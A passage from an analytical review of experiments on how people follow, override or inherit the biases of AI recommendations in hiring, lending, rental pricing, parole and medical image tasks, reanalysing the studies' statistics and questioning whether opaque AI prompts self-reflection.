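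The real participants did better than random, since they overrode wrong recommendations more often than right ones in every group, but gendered highlights didn't widen the gap between those two rates.

A measured gap can also shrink because of how researchers count. In the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, bias seemed to fall without judgement improving. Accuracy stayed at about 60% whether people worked alone, with AI advice, or with advice and a display of the AI's bias. The display didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI either (57% against 59%). But the average difference between a participant's accuracy for men and for women fell from 24 points when working alone to 17 with advice and 11 with both advice and the display.

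However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the display. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's difference and ignored its direction, so chance errors could not cancel out. An unbiased person with 60% accuracy would show an average difference of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, and the observed differences are no larger. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers of decisions harmless, but this calculation suggests that they could account for the whole improvement on this measure. The same is true of ethnicity, where the differences were 27, 17 and 11 points.

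### Does hiding the explanation make people reflect?

Conformity to the AI was about 60% in the group without highlights, between 61% for the group shown task-relevant highlights and 57% for the group shown gendered ones, and not clearly different from either. If missing explanations make people examine themselves, the group without highlights should have followed the AI least.

People without explanations showed no sign of extra effort. They took just over ten minutes to finish the survey, while the other two groups took between twelve and thirteen. The comparison is poor because the other groups also had highlights to look at and fairness questions to answer. Participants described what information they had used to tell professors from teachers, and Schoeffer and colleagues found that the groups thought about the distinction in much the same way. But the question was about the candidates,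 and someone could answer it without considering their own bias.

The group without explanations did slightly better than the other two only on selective overriding. Its members overrode wrong recommendations 19 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 14 points for the task-relevant group and 16 for the gendered group. But by the formula above, this comparison is equivalent to the one for accuracy, and the difference isn't significant.

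The last test was whether final decisions are less biased than a blend of human and model decisions. Nobody in this experiment judged the biographies without the AI, so we don't have the human gender gap needed to calculate that blend. Without highlights, the gender gap in people's decisions was somewhat smaller than with task-relevant highlights and larger than with gendered ones. People who could see the AI using gender went against stereotypes most, so if anything made people think about bias, it was an explanation.

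The design supports this conclusion more firmly than a comparison of two models could. Both groups received identical advice, so any difference between them must come from the highlights or chance, not from the AI's own bias or its overlap with human errors.

A drawback of the experiment is its very small set of candidates. All 600 people judged the same three female professors whom the AI misclassified, so the results show more about how people vary than about how biographies do. Highlights might have a different effect on a biography that contains "she" alongside much stronger evidence of a university career. They also draw attention to some words and away from others, so they can change how people read a candidate's biography as well as what they think of the AI.

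### When people's first answers already match the AI's

Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, did collect people's judgements before showing them any advice. In one experiment participants decided who was eligible for credit, and in the other they predicted which convicts would reoffend. Each person judged ten profiles, saw the AI's recommendation for each, and then made a final decision. The analysis covers 134 people in the credit experiment and 132 in the reoffending experiment.

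The AI was right 80% of the time in every condition. For half the participants, it gave a positive answer for 40% of both men and women. For the others, it did so for 60% of men and 20% of women. In the credit task, these are acceptance rates. An AI is fair in this study if it accepts women and men equally often, whereas the gender gap used so far counts only qualified candidates.

Zipperling and colleagues expected people to follow an AI whose bias resembled their own. They scored the match from 0 to 1:

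alignment = 1 − ½ × (difference in acceptance rates for men + difference in acceptance rates for women)

where each difference is between the person's first answers and the AI's, ignoring its sign. In both tasks, people with higher alignment overrode the AI less. They also rated it as fairer, which the researchers connect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

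Much of the result for overriding follows from how Zipperling and colleagues counted overrides. They included every final decision that differed from the AI's, even if the person had never changed their mind. Suppose a lender approves everyone, while the AI approves 40% of each sex. His alignment is 0.4, and he disagrees with the AI on 60% of applicants. In general, someone who ignores the AI will override a share of at least 1 − alignment of its recommendations. People could therefore show the reported pattern without noticing anything about the AI's bias. A better test would measure how often people switched when their first answer differed from the AI's.

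A second measure of alignment compared the gap between a person's acceptance rates for men and women with the same gap for the AI. This measure is closer to what most people would mean by sharing a bias, but it had no significant effect on overriding in either task.

It did predict how far the fairness of the final decisions was from the AI's. Again, some of this is automatic, since people who keep their first answers keep their first bias. The slope in the researchers' equation would have been −2 if everyone had ignored the AI and zero if everyone had copied it. In the credit task it was −0.99, so roughly half of the original difference remained in the final decisions. For example, a lender who at first approved 40 percentage points more men than women, and then got advice from an AI that treated them equally, would end up approving about 20 points more men, as blending predicts. The published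 equation for the reoffending task gives negative differences for almost everyone, so it can't be read the same way.

The practical warning still holds despite the arithmetic. An employer or bank can use an AI that accepts women and men equally often and still get unequal decisions, because reviewers can override it to suit their own preferences.

Zipperling and colleagues also showed half their participants which facts mattered most to the AI overall. In the credit task, this roughly doubled the odds of overriding a recommendation, which would raise an override rate of 20% to 33%, for example. In the reoffending task, it made no difference.

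## Loan and rental decisions with explanations of a biased model

Schoeffer and colleagues found that people went against stereotypes most when highlighted words showed them that an AI was using gender. In a harder test of this finding, researchers deliberately trained biased models for two experiments, one on loans and one on rental housing. They compared people who saw an explanation of the model's predictions with people who didn't. In the loan experiment, participants also wrote down their reasons, which provides some direct evidence of whether they were thinking about bias.

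### Gender, or a college that gives it away

A model has a *direct* bias if it uses gender itself to make predictions, and an *indirect* bias if it uses a *proxy*, a feature that correlates with gender. For example, a lender's model that doesn't have gender as an input but gives lower scores to graduates of Bryn Mawr, a women's college, will still disadvantage women. US law forbids lenders to consider gender, so their models are more likely to have indirect biases.

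An explanation makes direct bias easier to notice than bias through a proxy. Anyone can see the problem if a chart shows that "female" lowered an applicant's score, but if the chart lists "Bryn Mawr College" instead, the reader has to know that it is a women's college.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested both kinds with 350 people from Prolific. Each participant predicted whether 20 loan applicants would repay on time or late. The profiles came from the lending website Prosper and included the loan size and the applicant's occupation and home state. Since the real data don't include gender, the researchers assigned one to each applicant so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men repaid on time. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw a university instead, which was sometimes a women's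 college.

All participants saw the model's prediction. A bar chart also showed 206 of them how far each feature had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late", while the other 144 saw no chart. The model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum like the bag-of-words model in the hiring experiment, so here too the model was readable and people without a chart lacked only its explanation.

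In each batch of ten applicants, the model approved two of the five women and three of the five men. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by *gender parity*:

gender parity = approval rate for women / approval rate for men

The model's parity was 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. A parity of 1 means equal approval rates, and US anti-discrimination rules treat anything below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Parity covers every applicant, including those who won't repay, as do the acceptance rates in the credit experiment by Zipperling and colleagues.

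The researchers didn't mention fairness during the first ten applicants. They then told all participants that the model's parity was below 0.8 and gave them ten more applicants.

### Explanations made approvals less equal

The table shows how the people with charts differed from the people without them on the first ten applicants. A dagger marks the differences that Goyal and colleagues report as significant.

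| | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate for women | −0.13† | −0.07† |
| Approval rate for men | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gender parity | −0.13† | −0.10† |
| Accuracy | +0.04† | +0.02† |
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89† | +0.11 |
| Share who named unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +0.33† | −0.03 |

When the chart showed the model using gender, people rated the model almost a point less fair, and many more of them named unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. They also approved fewer women. The approval rate for women fell by 0.13, or about 13 more rejections for every 100 women. When the chart showed the model using university instead, people didn't notice anything unfair, and they again approved fewer women.

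Much as in the hiring experiment, people who couldn't see the model's reasoning were less biased and less accurate than people who could. Here, though, both groups had the same model, and its approval rates for women and for men didn't differ between the groups, so a less biased model can't explain the difference.

Because the researchers had changed the applicants' genders, they had no true outcomes to score decisions against, so they estimated each applicant's chance of repaying from the real data and the assigned gender. If half of all applicants repay, a woman and a man whose other details give each an even chance are scored as having a 40% and a 60% chance. Someone who approves both has an expected accuracy of 0.50, while someone who approves only the man has 0.60. This scoring method therefore lowers accuracy for people who treat the two alike, and at least some of the accuracy gain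 from explanations comes from going along with the bias.

### What people wrote about gender

Participants had to justify four of their ten decisions in each batch, one for each combination of gender and prediction. Goyal and colleagues searched for words related to gender or universities and read the justifications that contained them.

Before the researchers disclosed the bias, people without charts rarely mentioned gender in their justifications, even though the profile showed it. People with charts often wrote that they were trying to ignore gender. If a missing explanation makes people examine their own judgement for bias, those without charts should have mentioned gender more often than those with charts.

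In the university task, people without explanations justified their decisions with their own impressions of the colleges. One had never heard of Kenyon College, and another thought that a mixed college wasn't very prestigious, although the model counted mixed colleges in an applicant's favour. People with charts adopted the model's bias against women's colleges and wrote that graduates of these colleges hadn't gone to a good college. Withholding the explanation therefore made people more independent of the model, but they relied on hunches instead, and nothing suggests that they checked them.

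This is fairly good evidence against the self-reflection hypothesis, with some limits. Goyal and colleagues describe how common each kind of justification was but don't publish counts. People wrote their reasons after deciding, so they may have tidied them up. A chart with a bar labelled "gender" prompts people to write about gender, while someone without a chart could have thought about gender but written about the loan amount. Asking for reasons probably made everyone think harder, which could have hidden a difference in effort between the groups.

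### How people can ignore gender and still approve fewer women

Explanations made people try to ignore gender but also made their decisions less equal. There are several ways this could happen.

The people who wrote about gender may have been a minority. Suppose 100 participants each judge a woman whom the model expects to repay late. Without a chart, 40 of them approve her. With a chart, 25 people think about gender and 15 of those approve her, but the other 75 find the chart convincing and only 5 of them approve her. Approvals fall from 40 to 20, even though most people who mention gender override the model. These numbers are invented, but they fit Goyal and colleagues' finding that participants who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to answer "complete" or "neutral".

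A second reason is that the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the model. Someone who distrusted a "late" prediction because of the gender bar and answered "neutral" was therefore recorded as having rejected the woman.

Ignoring a feature is also harder than it sounds. Suppose the chart shows −3 for gender, −1 for the loan amount and +2 for employment. The total is −2, so the model predicts "late". Without gender the total would be +1, and the prediction should flip. A reader who only counts the bars sees two against and one in favour, and agrees with the model. One participant did much the same even after learning about the bias, agreeing that a woman would be late because she had more negatives than positives. Goyal and colleagues note that without gender, the positives would have outweighed the negatives.

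Heavier reliance on the model could account for the whole drop in approvals. Nobody in this experiment judged applicants without the AI, so the weight people gave it is unknown. But suppose that people left alone would approve 70% of women and 70% of men. The model approves 40% and 60%. If charts raised the weight on the model by 0.43, approvals would fall by

women: 0.43 × (0.70 − 0.40) ≈ 0.13

men: 0.43 × (0.70 − 0.60) ≈ 0.04

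which are the changes in the table. An even blend can produce them without anyone treating women and men differently. Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI in general also made less equal decisions, as one would expect if reliance was the main cause.

The people without charts, then, were probably fairer because they leaned less on a biased model.

### Telling people that the model is biased

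After the tenth applicant, everyone learned that the model had failed the 0.8 test. Some of those who saw universities also learned how strongly each one correlated with gender. The rest learned only the general point that models can discriminate through proxies. The table shows how much parity changed after this disclosure.

| What participants learned | Without explanations | With explanations |
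|---|---|---|
| The model's bias (gender shown) | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| The model's bias (university shown) | +0.04 | +0.10† |
| The model's bias and which colleges are women's | +0.06 | +0.16† |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that disclosure makes decisions fairer when people also have explanations, at least for indirect bias. The evidence that it helps only with explanations is thin. The groups without charts were smaller, with 45 to 51 people each compared with 68 or 69, so the same change was less likely to be significant. The biggest difference between the columns is 0.10, or about 1.6 standard errors. The people with charts also had a larger loss of fairness to recover.

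Disclosing the bias roughly cancelled out the harm that the explanations had done. Compared with people who had neither a chart nor a disclosure, people who had both differed in parity by +0.01, −0.03 and +0.03 in the three cases, and none of these differences is significant. The estimates for people who were told about the bias but never saw a chart are slightly better in every row, though any of them could be due to chance.

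The study also had no group that judged the second ten applicants without hearing about the bias, so practice or tiredness might account for some of the change. Some participants dismissed the bias when they heard about it. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether it was happening. That participant was reflecting on bias but lacked the information to act on it. Daish and colleagues tried to supply something closer to that information with their charts of a model's bias in parole decisions.

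### Bids for rooms in New York

The loan experiment had no unaided group and ended while everyone was still using the AI. *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, by Wang, Liang and Yin, reports an experiment that included an unaided group and also observed participants' decisions after they stopped using the AI. It examined race instead of gender.

Participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York, using real Airbnb listings. Each listing came with 21 facts, including the host's race, and a client's budget of $200 or $250. The host had a hidden asking price. Participants earned half of the remaining budget if their bid was at least that high, and nothing otherwise. For example, a bid of $150 earned $25 (in experimental money) if the budget was $200 and the asking price was $120. The best strategy was to guess the asking price and bid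 just above it.

The researchers kept the answers of 459 participants, who were in five groups. One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's estimate of the asking price, from either a low-bias or a high-bias model, with or without an explanation. Both models were linear regressions, but the researchers forced the low-bias one to predict similar prices for Black and White hosts. The explanation coloured each fact red if it raised the estimate and blue if it lowered it. For the high-bias model, the colours showed that having a Black host lowered the estimate by a relatively large amount.

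Wang and colleagues divided each bid by the client's budget and subtracted the average for White hosts from the average for Black hosts. Zero means equal bids, and a negative number means lower bids to Black hosts. They compared all ten listings, and also a pair of near-identical listings that differed mainly in the host's race. These are the medians:

| | All ten listings | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|
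| Low-bias AI | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| High-bias AI | −0.082 | −0.032 |
| No explanation | −0.011 | 0 |
| Explanation | −0.023 | −0.036 |

On a $200 budget, a disparity of −0.082 comes to about $16 less for Black hosts. People working alone and people with the low-bias AI were close to unbiased. People with the high-bias AI were clearly more biased than either group, though less biased than the AI.

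Explanations again made people less fair, but the evidence is weaker than in the loan experiment. The difference was $2 or $3 over all ten listings (*p* = 0.025) and about $7 on the matched pair (*p* = 0.032). Both tests pool the two models. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups two at a time, they found no significant difference between people who used the same model with and without an explanation. An explanation that reveals a heavy penalty for Black hosts ought to matter more than one that shows race barely counting, but we can't tell from the pooled result whether it did.

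Wang and colleagues also measured the AI's influence on each bid. This influence is again the weight on the model, calculated for each listing from the average bid of people working alone.

The self-reflection hypothesis predicts that people will resist the model most where its advice is biased, but in the rental decisions they did the reverse. When the high-bias AI suggested a lower price than people would have bid alone, its influence was about 0.09 greater for Black hosts than for White hosts. There was no such difference with the low-bias AI. An even blend of people's own judgments and the AI's advice can't explain the difference with the high-bias AI, but it is enough to explain the loan results.

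Without explanations, the median difference in influence between Black and White hosts was zero for these downward suggestions. With explanations it was 0.045, meaning people cut Black hosts' bids more, though this was just short of significance (*p* = 0.061). So the AI's low estimates influenced the typical person without an explanation equally for both races. That is fairer than the result with explanations, but if people had selectively overridden the low estimates for Black hosts, the difference would have been negative.

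Both research teams suspect that explanations gave people a way to justify the bias as a real pattern in the data, and in these two experiments the pattern was real. The loan researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into their data, and White hosts in the Airbnb data charged $27 a night more than Black hosts after the researchers matched the listings on size, neighbourhood and reviews. A participant who learned from the colours that Black hosts charge less had learned something that could earn money. Explanations might do less harm if the model's bias were an error, as when a hiring model overlooks surgeons because they are women, but neither experiment tested this.

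### After the AI is gone

People's decisions after the AI is removed could help to separate reflection from imitation, because while it is present, its advice also influences what they decide. If using an opaque model has made people doubt their own judgement, some of that doubt should persist and leave them less biased than people who never had the model. Those who copied a biased model may instead have learned to decide as it does, and should be more biased.

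Wang and colleagues told participants that their free trial of the AI had ended and gave them ten more listings. They found no significant difference in racial disparity among the five groups, either over all ten listings or on a matched pair. Goyal and colleagues write that explanations in this experiment left people less fair even after the AI was removed, but Wang and colleagues report no such effect.

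This is evidence against lasting imitation in this setting. It is much weaker evidence about lasting reflection, because people who had never used the AI were already close to unbiased, so there was almost no bias for reflection to correct. The comparison was also noisy because participants saw different listings, drawn at random from a larger pool. Wang and colleagues add that ten listings may have been too few for people to learn the AI's pattern, and that participants never found out during the task whether its estimates were accurate.

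Longer exposure to a simpler bias does affect people's later decisions. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found that people who had used a biased AI on a mock medical task kept making the AI's mistakes when they worked without it. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), asked 175 students to classify images of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI helped with 60 images and was wrong about ten, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then classified 25 images alone.

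Students who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the 40/60 images with the AI and 19% afterwards without it. On the mirror-image 60/40 samples, which are just as hard but which the AI had always classified correctly, they misclassified only 3% without the AI. The difference is due to the AI's bias, which the students retained after they stopped using it. They had copied the AI even though they knew roughly how often it was wrong, estimating its error rate at 22% when it was 17%.

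Among students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, the error rates on the 40/60 images were 13% with the AI and 7% after it was removed. The difference between the groups after removal wasn't significant in this experiment, but in the next one a general warning about AI errors and bias reduced how much of the bias people retained. The task has nothing to do with prejudice. Nobody saw an explanation, so the people who kept the AI's bias had been using an opaque AI. Any self-examination that opacity alone prompted didn't stop them from copying mistakes they could see on the screen.

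### Professionals with more at stake

Most of these participants were online workers or students, but for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times, and earned money based on how well one of the chosen applicants had done on a real task. Some had no AI, some had a fair AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

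The last group used the discriminatory AI. The researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them the grade it gave each applicant for gender. This group followed this AI as often as others followed the fair AI. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men, even though nobody followed either AI closely. When an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

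Every AI in this experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show whether an opaque AI would have done less harm. They show that a disclosure and an explanation together can fail with people who make such decisions for a living. Incentives may be part of the reason, since most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals described similar incentives in their jobs, saying that they saw themselves as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

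In contrast, *1 + 1 > 2?* found that explanations can help. It reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company that varied how much information loan evaluators had about applicants and whether they saw the model's explanations. Neither extra information nor explanations helped alone. With both, evaluators achieved a lower default rate than the model did alone, and the gender gap shrank. The researchers attribute this to "active rethinking", in which evaluators connected new details about an applicant with others they had overlooked and caught some of the model's mistakes. This is close to what the self-reflection hypothesis describes, but these evaluators could see the model's explanations and had plenty of other information to check them against.

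## Hiring experiments with unexplained AI scores and recommendations

The microloan evaluators could check the model's reasons against what they knew about an applicant, but evaluators in two hiring experiments saw only an AI's verdict. The verdict was a number in the first experiment, where the gap between women and men shrank. It was a tick or a cross in the second, where evaluators came to favour whichever race the AI favoured.

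### A score out of 100 for web developers

For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real job for a web developer in the United States. They then paid 507 people from the tech industry, 84% of whom had been involved in hiring, to rate four applicants each, two women and two men. Evaluators read a short profile of each applicant and the applicant's written answers to five interview questions, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the person would do the job. They knew their ratings would help decide who got hired.

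One group of evaluators saw the applicants' first names and another saw no names. A third saw the names plus a score out of 100 from a commercial AI tool that had read the same interview answers. Evaluators had no information about how the tool arrived at a score or whether it was fair. The tool was a black box because its maker keeps its workings secret.

| | Names | No names | Names and AI score |
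|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for men | 74.5 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| Average rating for women | 71.6 | 73.5 | 55.7 |
| Women minus men | −2.9 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

Evaluators who saw only names rated women significantly lower than men (*p* = 0.03). The other two groups did not rate women and men significantly differently, and Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI score removed the gap.

The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The gap shrank by 1.8 points, and a direct test of the change gives a *p*-value between 0.22 and 0.32, depending on which other variables the analysis adjusts for. An experiment would need about eight times as many evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. Even the difference between the groups with and without names is significant only after adjusting for the applicants' backgrounds.

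The effect is clearer among the highest ratings, which matter most for a shortlist. At the 90th percentile, women were about three points behind men without the AI score and nearly five points ahead with it. A direct test estimated this change at 6.6 points (*p* = 0.02) but detected no change at the 50th or 75th percentile.

### How far the AI's own scores explain the smaller gap

The AI gave women an average score of 32 and men 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evaluators who saw these scores became much harsher. Their average rating fell from 73 to 56, about 40% of the way to the AI's average of 31.

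With a weight of 0.40, blending predicts a gap of −1.7 if the AI treated women and men alike, and −0.9 if its two-point preference for women was real. The observed gap of −1.1 is between these, so blending could explain it without any self-reflection. The weight is only a rough guide, however, because an evaluator who learns that 31 is a typical score might lower every score by the same amount, which would reduce the average without changing the gap.

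Only 8% of evaluators' ratings fell within five points of the AI's score, so they weren't just copying it, but they tended to favour men when they departed from it. They rated women below the AI's score six percentage points more often than they did men (*p* = 0.02), and rated men above it six points more often than women (*p* = 0.07). Evaluators who were correcting a bias against women should have done the reverse.

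The best sign of self-correction comes from the roughly 40% of evaluators who said that men are better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points below men without the AI score but only 0.6 points below with it. They gave the AI less weight than other evaluators, about 0.3 compared with nearly 0.5, so blending alone would have left a gap of almost four points. Perhaps seeing a woman's score made some of them question the stereotype. But the difference between the observed gap and the one expected from blending is only about 1.4 standard errors, and Avery and colleagues had not planned this analysis. The researchers also asked about the stereotype after the ratings, when the AI's scores could already have changed people's answers.

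Avery and colleagues then estimated the effect of a biased tool by lowering the AI's scores for women. They calculated that women would do worse than without AI only if the tool cut their scores by about 25%, and then only for the most selective jobs. Part of that margin comes from a companion experiment's finding that more women finished their applications when they expected AI to assess them. The calculation assumes that evaluators would give a biased tool as much weight as a fair one. That assumption should be too pessimistic if unexplained advice makes people examine their judgement.

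### Ticks and crosses with a racial bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to biased recommendations. They recruited 528 participants online in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, eight of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

On each screen, participants saw five male candidates and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any choice that included him, so every remaining choice had two people from one racial group and one from the other. They signalled race through names and memberships, such as "Asian Student Union", and used work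 histories that other people had rated about equally good.

Participants made their first choice without AI. In the next three, a green tick marked the candidates the AI recommended and a red cross marked the rest. Participants read in the instructions that information about the AI's reasons might also appear, but Wilson and colleagues describe only the job description, the résumés and the recommendations on the screen. The researchers set the recommendations themselves instead of using a real model, and made them neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They based the moderate level on how strongly three real language models had favoured White candidates, and reversed its direction for some participants. At the severe level, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

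The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and how often participants chose two White candidates out of three.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
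| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People followed the most biased recommendations 85% to 91% of the time. When the bias was moderate, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between people's choices and the AI's.

Everyone had to choose at least one candidate from each group, so the 90% figure corresponds to selecting 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others, not to nine out of ten selected candidates being White. The ratio of these two selection rates is 0.58, far below the 0.8 threshold in US anti-discrimination rules.

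People were less biased than the AI only when its bias was severe. This could be mild resistance, but when the AI favours one group every time, any independent choice can only make the overall result more balanced. A few participants who ignored the ticks would have the same effect.

A better hint of resistance comes from the 15% of participants who said afterwards that the recommendations hadn't been important to them. Severe bias that matched racial stereotypes about jobs changed their choices by only four percentage points on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. They may have recognised the familiar stereotype and discounted it, but missed a bias they weren't expecting. There were only about 20 such people for each combination of job status and direction of bias, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The recommendations were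 unexplained in both cases, so if the difference is real, it arose because people recognised one bias and not the other.

### An association test before the résumés

Wilson and colleagues also asked everyone to take an *implicit association test*, which takes about five minutes and tries to measure associations people may not be aware of. Participants use two keys to sort faces or surnames by race, and words such as "competent" and "unskilled" by status. In some rounds, White faces share a key with the high-status words, and in others with the low-status words. Someone who sorts faster in the first arrangement probably associates being White with high status.

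Half the participants took the test before screening résumés and half took it afterwards. Taking it first might prompt reflection, because people can feel themselves slow down when "competent" shares a key with Black faces. The researchers had told participants that the test was about speed and accuracy, but sorting faces by race could easily have made them guess that the study was about prejudice. Some may then have chosen differently because they didn't want to look biased.

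Taking the test first made choices less stereotypical. Participants became about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status ones. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) summarises this as a 13% drop in bias. None of the individual shifts was statistically significant, but taking the test first did significantly change how much people's preferences depended on the status of the job (*p* = 0.006).

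That result comes from the choices people made without AI, because the statistical model uses those choices as its baseline. The published coefficients allow a more detailed comparison:

| Choices without AI (calculated) | Two White candidates, high-status jobs | Two White candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés first | 56% | 35% |
| Association test first | 42% | 48% |

People who went straight to the résumés therefore showed racial bias. They favoured White candidates more for the better jobs, which the overall averages of 49% and 41% partly hide. Those who took the test first leaned slightly the other way.

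Wilson and colleagues suggest that the test can make people more resilient to biased AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The test's effect on stereotyping was on average about a quarter as large when people had recommendations as when they didn't. This difference could be due to chance, as the effect did not depend significantly on the recommendations (*p* = 0.62). A smaller effect would still make sense if a reminder about stereotypes changes only a person's own judgement, because it can't do much when that person follows the AI almost all the time.

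People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. Wilson and colleagues therefore think that other ways of making people aware of stereotypes might work as well. Any effect the test had occurred without a change in how opaque the AI was.

### Equal opacity, opposite results

The participants screening résumés followed the biased recommendations, so seeing a recommendation without an explanation was not enough to make them correct their biases. In the web developer experiment, evaluators who saw an unexplained score became somewhat less biased, if the change was real at all. The simplest account of both results is that people moved towards the AI's judgments. This would reduce bias in the web developer experiment, where the tool treated women and men about equally, but create or enlarge it in the résumé experiment, where the simulated recommendations favoured one race.

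Comparing these two studies can't establish this by itself. In one, tech workers rated real applicants, while in the other, online participants chose among invented ones. The studies also measured different biases and used different kinds of AI output.

The résumé experiment provides a cleaner test because Wilson and colleagues decided at random whether the AI would favour White candidates or their rivals, and its recommendations were equally opaque either way. Yet for high-status jobs, the share of choices with two White candidates ranged from 9% to 90%, and only the AI's bias can explain a range that wide. In the University of Washington's account, Wilson similarly says that people are more likely to make unbiased decisions if developers tune the models well.

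However, this was a hard test for self-reflection. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so the ticks were almost the only job-related reason to prefer one over another. A participant with no racial preference could have used the ticks to break ties and still made severely biased choices. Real candidates differ more, and recruiters who have their own reasons to prefer someone may be more willing to disagree with an AI. The web developer evaluators, who had interview answers to read, gave the AI much less weight.

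The bias was also hard to detect from a single screen. If an AI recommended two of the four qualified candidates at random, both would come from the same racial group a third of the time. Each participant saw only one set of severely biased recommendations, so the choice of two White candidates might have looked like a coincidence. Reviewers who saw hundreds of such screens would be more likely to notice the pattern, with or without an explanation.

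A defender of the hypothesis could also say that self-reflection corrects people's own bias but doesn't protect them from the model's. The neutral recommendations test this version more fairly, and one comparison supports it. Among people who had not yet taken the association test, the 21-point difference between high-status and low-status jobs disappeared when they saw neutral recommendations. The change is about 2.3 standard errors by a rough calculation from the published coefficients. But this comparison was picked from many, and the choice without AI always came first, so practice could have caused the change. A balanced pair of ticks may also have suggested that both groups were equally strong.

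Even if this version is right, it would be little help to an employer with a biased model, because people would have to examine their own judgement and then distrust the AI enough to act on that judgement.

These experiments can show that opacity isn't enough to make people resist a biased AI. But neither included an interpretable model or an explanation for comparison, so they can't show whether understanding the AI would have made people more or less biased. Participants who followed the severe recommendations about 90% of the time might have followed them even more closely with a persuasive explanation, as people did with the biased loan model, or less closely if the explanation had revealed that the AI was using race.

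Neither experiment could measure accuracy, because the résumé task had no best candidates to find and Avery and colleagues didn't know which applicants would turn out to be good web developers. Later evidence suggests that relying on such a tool could improve accuracy as well as fairness. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately assessed interviews from 1,019 applicants for tech jobs. Shortlists based on the AI's scores contained over ten percentage points more women than those based on the recruiters' scores. The AI's scores were also generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting how applicants' careers had gone a year later. The recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have used them. But blending predicts that giving such a tool some weight would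 have led them to choose more women and make better predictions, whether or not they could follow its reasoning.

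## Recruiters using recommendations at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, use an AI's recommendations in their everyday work. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers analysed the portal's records of whom recruiters contacted for 58,765 jobs. Recruiters who used the AI's list contacted women and men at more equal rates than recruiters who didn't, and than they would have by contacting only the AI's top candidates. But recruiters chose when to use the list, so differences between the jobs could account for most or all of the apparent benefit.

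### From advertisement to contacts

For each advertised job, a Jobindex recruiter looks through a database of CVs and contacts 15 to 25 suitable people. The AI offers her a list of 100 candidates. She can go through the list and then search the database herself, or skip the list and only search. She sees a short summary of each candidate and can click on it to see more. In the 27 months from April 2023, recruiters used the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695.

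The AI is a cross-encoder, a neural network that reads a job advertisement and a CV together and estimates how well they match. Kaya and Bogers described the method in *An Exploration of Sentence-Pair Classification for Algorithmic Recruiting* (2023). They started with BERT, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows another, and trained it further on past matches and mismatches between CVs and jobs. A common alternative turns the advertisement and the CV into separate lists of numbers and compares the lists. Reading both texts together lets the network relate a phrase in the CV to a particular requirement, but recruiters have no simple table of weights to inspect.

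In September 2021, Jobindex removed names and photographs from the summaries so that recruiters wouldn't take gender into account. It also stopped asking new users for their gender, so Kaya and Bogers inferred the missing genders from first names. This worked well when a name indicated a gender, but gender remained unknown for about 23% of the CVs.

Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by gender parity, as in the loan experiment. Here it is the share of women contacted divided by the share of men contacted, so a ratio below 1 favours men. They pooled all the jobs in each month, calculated the ratio, and averaged the 27 monthly results.

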